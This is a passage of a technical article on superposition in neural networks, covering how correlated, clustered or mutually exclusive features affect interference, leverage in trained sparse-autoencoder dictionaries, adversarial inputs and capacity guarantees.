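Some errors also don't show up in second moments. For example, the triangle code fails only when all three features are active. Suppose each feature is active on 2% of inputs and each pair is active together on 0.04%, as if the features were independent. All three could still be active together on anywhere from none to 0.04% of inputs, while independence implies 0.0008%. The mean squared error is the same throughout this range, but the failure rate varies from zero to 50 times its value under independence.

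A single feature can easily have same-sign overlaps with ten unrelated features, because its direction only has to lean slightly towards each of theirs. Most features cannot have such overlaps at once unless the ten directions lean towards one another. If a code of unit-length directions reaches the lower bound on cross-talk, the squared read-offs average exactly ‖a‖²/d over all features, where a is the activation vector.

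Fifty perpendicular active directions give ‖a‖² = 50 and a typical read-off of 0.11. If they form five groups of ten with a cosine of 0.3 within each group, ‖a‖² is 185 and the typical read-off is 0.21. In such a code, co-activity raises the average interference across the layer only if it lengthens the activation vectors. Researchers could check whether it does by comparing vector lengths on real and shuffled active sets, which takes much less computation than finding every read-off.

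### Fewer possible active sets

Clusters of features that occur together don't increase interference on average if a designer draws the directions at random, without regard to the clusters. They can even strengthen a guarantee that covers every possible input, because they reduce the number of active sets in the union bound.

Suppose an input can combine any five of a million patterns, where each pattern is a fixed set of ten features and each feature belongs to ten patterns. Each input then has at most 50 active features, and there are about 8 × 10²⁷ combinations of patterns. By the union bound, about 31,000 neurons are enough to read every combination correctly with a random code, compared with 222,000 if any 50 features could be active together.

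Groups of ten reduce the required width about sevenfold here, although groups of ten with matching signs raised it tenfold in the previous example. The benefit requires directions that are independent of the groups. It also shrinks quickly if the patterns have exceptions. If each input can contain five more features of any kind, the required width doubles to about 63,000.

### Features that never occur together

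When two features exclude each other, pⱼₗ is zero and their joint term disappears from the second moment. This has little effect on typical interference. Suppose the features form independent groups, with at most one active feature in each. The variance of the interference is then at most Σ pⱼgⱼ², while for independent features it is Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)gⱼ². For rare features, the bound nearly equals the variance for independent features.

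Knowing that some features are never active together does little to improve the worst case if the code ignores it. Suppose a million features are divided into 50 groups of 20,000, with at most one feature active in each group. In a random code of 4,096 neurons, activating the eight features best aligned with an absent feature is enough to make the decoder wrongly report it as present. About 55% of the time, those eight features all belong to different groups, so an input can still activate them together. To improve the worst case, the designer has to build the code around the exclusions, for example by giving each group its own neurons.

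*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference between overlapping features. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are active, and alternating interference occurs when only one is. If each feature is active independently with a small probability p, the rate of alternating interference is proportional to p and the rate of simultaneous interference is proportional to p². The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p, so as features become rarer, simultaneous interference shrinks relative to the benefit but alternating interference does not. Toy models use superposition more when features are rare, and Gurnee and colleagues infer from this that simultaneous interference mainly determines whether these models use it.

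Features that are never active together, such as two different sequences of words at the same position, cause only alternating interference, where an active feature affects the readout of an inactive one. Two such features can safely share one neuron if their directions are opposite and the decoder uses a ReLU.

### Overlaps that help reconstruction

A positive overlap can also help when features are correlated. Suppose two features are always active together and share one neuron, each with a direction of 1/√2. Each read-off is then 1, with half coming from the feature itself and half from its partner. If one feature appears alone, both read-offs are 1/2, so the decoder cannot determine which feature is present.

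This works because each feature's own contribution to its read-off is less than 1. Write ℓ for that contribution, which is the squared length of vᵢ when the direction doubles as the read-off vector. The mean squared error of the read-off is

pᵢ(1 − ℓ)² − 2(1 − ℓ) Σ pᵢⱼgⱼ + E[I²].

When feature i overlaps positively with features that are often active alongside it, the middle term is negative, which reduces the error. At ℓ = 1 that term vanishes, and interference can only add to the squared error. The floor on cross-talk assumes ℓ = 1, so it doesn't account for this reduction.

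In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlations between features affect the directions trained networks give them. With enough room, the networks made the directions of correlated features perpendicular. With less room, they placed these directions close together, which made their interference positive, and with even less they merged them into one direction. They tended to give anticorrelated features negative overlaps.

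In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues used feature correlations taken from text. Each sample recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia. An autoencoder compressed this record into a much smaller number of activations and rebuilt it with a linear map, a bias and a ReLU. The words serve as known features, so the experiment does not need a sparse autoencoder to find them.

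The best purely linear autoencoder projects the data onto its directions of greatest variation. If the features vary along no more directions than there are neurons, reconstruction is exact, and interference from the other features adds exactly what each feature's own contribution lacks. The bound from Shi and colleagues, that a linear decoder can explain at most d/m of the variance, does not apply to such data because it assumes uncorrelated features.

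The projection also uses shorter directions. Their squared lengths sum to d, compared with about m when every feature has a direction of length 1 and a ReLU filters out the interference. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection. Prieto and colleagues found that words with related meanings formed clear clusters with 200 neurons and weaker ones with 800. With weight decay, the clusters were clear at 800 too.

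The network used both mechanisms, sometimes for the same word. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reconstructed value was 0.2. In 81% of the validation samples that contained it, other words such as "December" brought the value closer to 1. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames had R² values (shares of variance explained) above 0.5 on real samples but near zero when each appeared alone. When the usual context appeared without the word itself, the bias and ReLU suppressed the false positive. This also weakened the reconstruction of the word in an unusual context.

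A linear decoder with no ReLU recovered the twelve months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular. With 10,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance in 1,000 neurons, the average R² could be at most 0.1. This comparison exaggerates the effect of correlation, because months are common words and squared error gives more weight to features that vary a lot. In a model with 800 neurons, the 522 most frequent words passed an R² threshold of 0.5 with a linear decoder, and another 4,073 passed only with a nonlinear one. The remaining 5,405 words presumably failed with both.

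A sensible arrangement of directions does not show that the network stores words accurately. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed clusters by meaning, because the network had placed them along directions shared with related words without storing what distinguished them from those words.

These experiments show that training can turn interference into useful evidence on inputs like those in the training data, but they don't provide a guarantee for other combinations. Prieto and colleagues note that interference becomes less aligned with the signal when test correlations differ from those in training. Their small transformer also developed clusters and a circle of months, but they have not measured how much constructive interference large language models use.

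### Leverage in trained dictionaries

Borobia and colleagues compared trained directions with random ones using a quantity called leverage, which measures how easily a linear read-off can isolate a feature from the others. Let F be the d × d matrix Σ vⱼvⱼᵀ. For any read-off vector r, the squared responses to all features add up to rᵀFr. Among vectors that respond to feature i with exactly 1, the smallest possible total is 1/hᵢ, where

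hᵢ = vᵢᵀF⁻¹vᵢ

is the leverage of feature i. Subtracting the response to feature i itself leaves a total squared cross-talk of 1/hᵢ − 1. Each leverage is between 0 and 1, and together they add up to d, assuming that the directions span all d dimensions.

The three directions at 120 degrees each have a leverage of 2/3, so the total squared cross-talk is 1.5, which is the floor. If one feature instead has a neuron to itself and the other two share the second neuron, the leverages are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and the cross-talk rises to 2. Unequal leverage always raises the total, because 1/h grows faster as h falls. The excess over the floor therefore measures exactly how unevenly the leverage is spread, which Borobia and colleagues call leverage dispersion.

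All 40 released matrices that were measured had more cross-talk than a random code of the same shape, even with the best linear read-offs for each matrix. Of the 40, 24 were sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 were output matrices from the MLP blocks of one language model. Their mean squared cross-talk was 0.55% to 20.2% above the floor, while seven random codes came within 0.05% of it. Even the largest excess raises the typical cross-talk by only about 10%.

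EleutherAI, a research group, trained two sets of autoencoders with the same method on the same text, one for the language model SmolLM2-135M and the other for a randomly initialised copy. Comparing these sets helps show whether fitting an autoencoder causes the excess. On the copy, cross-talk was 0.38% to 0.65% above the floor, and it was lower than on the trained model at all ten layers. This is good evidence that the excess reflects something the language model learned, though it comes from a single pair of models.

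Low leverage also limits how many features can be active before a linear read-off fails. If feature i has low leverage, its direction is a weighted sum of the other directions with small weights. Moving the negative terms to the other side of that equation gives two equal vectors, one the average activation over inputs that contain feature i and the other the average over inputs that don't. No linear read-off with a threshold can classify all those inputs correctly, because the same vector would have to fall on both sides of the threshold.

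With a million features and 4,096 neurons, a feature of average leverage must fail for some input once 66 features can be active, and a feature with a quarter of that leverage must fail once 34 can be. Every code has at least one feature with average leverage or less, so every code of this size must fail for some input by 66 active features, whatever its thresholds. For the released matrices, failure became certain at 13 to 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than for the matching random codes.

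Borobia and colleagues stress that these levels are worst cases, not typical use. But they go too far in describing the random code as "still safe" between the two levels. Their test can only prove that a feature fails, so actual failure may begin much earlier. With the number of latents normally active in these autoencoders, the test already rules out nearly every feature of the random codes too.

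The measurements use only the directions, so pairs of features that never occur together count as much as pairs that often do. A trained dictionary could therefore have more average cross-talk than a random code but less interference on real text. The measurements also include the directions of latents that never activate, although these don't affect the autoencoder's output.

Training can also improve the worst case. Borobia and colleagues trained networks of 50 to 400 neurons on sparse synthetic features, with twice as many features as neurons, and computed the exact number of active features at which linear reading first fails. Codes trained with a fourth-power error could handle every set of up to 4 active features at the smallest width and 10 at the largest, compared with 3 and 8 for random codes. With squared error, at least one feature became unreadable as soon as two features could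 be active. The relative advantage of the fourth-power codes over random codes shrank from 42% to 18% as the width grew, so it may not carry over to large layers.

### Inputs chosen to cause errors

An optimised search can find harmful combinations that are too rare for random sampling to find. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied small input changes optimised to make a classifier err. In synthetic networks, these changes closely matched the pattern predicted from the overlaps between feature directions. When every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. Image classifiers showed a similar but weaker relation, which faded as the layer before the output became wider.

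The experiments show that superposition is enough to create this weakness, but not that it is the only cause. They also test a somewhat different threat from the one in the capacity theorems, since an optimised change can alter many feature values slightly instead of activating k chosen features. Stevinson and colleagues compared the directions of optimised and random changes, but not how often each caused an error. They state that natural data avoids the harmful combinations but do not measure how often these occur in it.

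Adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately misleading inputs, need not reduce superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that the effect depends on how difficult the task is relative to the network's capacity, and that on simple tasks the number of features can grow. This is evidence against superposition being the main cause of vulnerability to such inputs, because if it were, adversarial training should reliably reduce it.

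### The guarantees compared

Exclusion between features further weakens a guarantee that holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs. If the features form 50 groups of 20,000 and only one feature in each group can be active at a time, only about 3 in 10²¹ sets of 50 features remain possible. The failure rate among those sets could therefore be about 3 × 10²⁰ times the stated fraction.

In the table, "holds" means the result still applies. "Loosens" means it still applies to unrestricted inputs, but the structure may allow a narrower layer. "Breaks" means the result no longer supports a conclusion about these inputs or this code, though the network may still work. Adler and Shavit's parameter-counting argument gives a minimum width, not a guarantee of accuracy.

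| Result | Active count varies but never exceeds k | Related features cluster | Some features exclude each other | Training fits directions to data | Someone chooses inputs to cause errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every active set | Holds: it covers all sets of up to k features | Loosens: fewer sets can occur | Loosens: some harmful sets cannot occur | Holds if the trained code passes a check such as the coherence test | Holds for up to k active features |
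| Random active set | Holds: smaller random sets interfere less | Breaks if overlaps within a cluster share a sign | Holds: typical interference barely changes | Breaks: the trained code needs its own test | Breaks: the choice can be one of the rare failures |
| Fixed list of inputs | Holds if no set on the list exceeds k | Holds: the list may contain any sets | Holds: the list may contain any sets | Breaks: the directions depend on the inputs | Holds for inputs chosen before the code is drawn, breaks for later ones |
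| All but a negligible fraction | Holds if later layers of the circuit also stay within k | Breaks as a failure rate: text may favour the excluded sets | Breaks as a failure rate if few sets remain possible | Breaks: the proof needs fresh random weights | Breaks: the choice can come from the excluded fraction |
| Parameter counting | Holds if k is at least 2, so that an AND can be true | Loosens slightly: ANDs that are always true together need no order | Loosens: ANDs of exclusive features are never true | Holds: it counts parameter settings, however training finds them | Holds: harder inputs cannot reduce the parameters needed |
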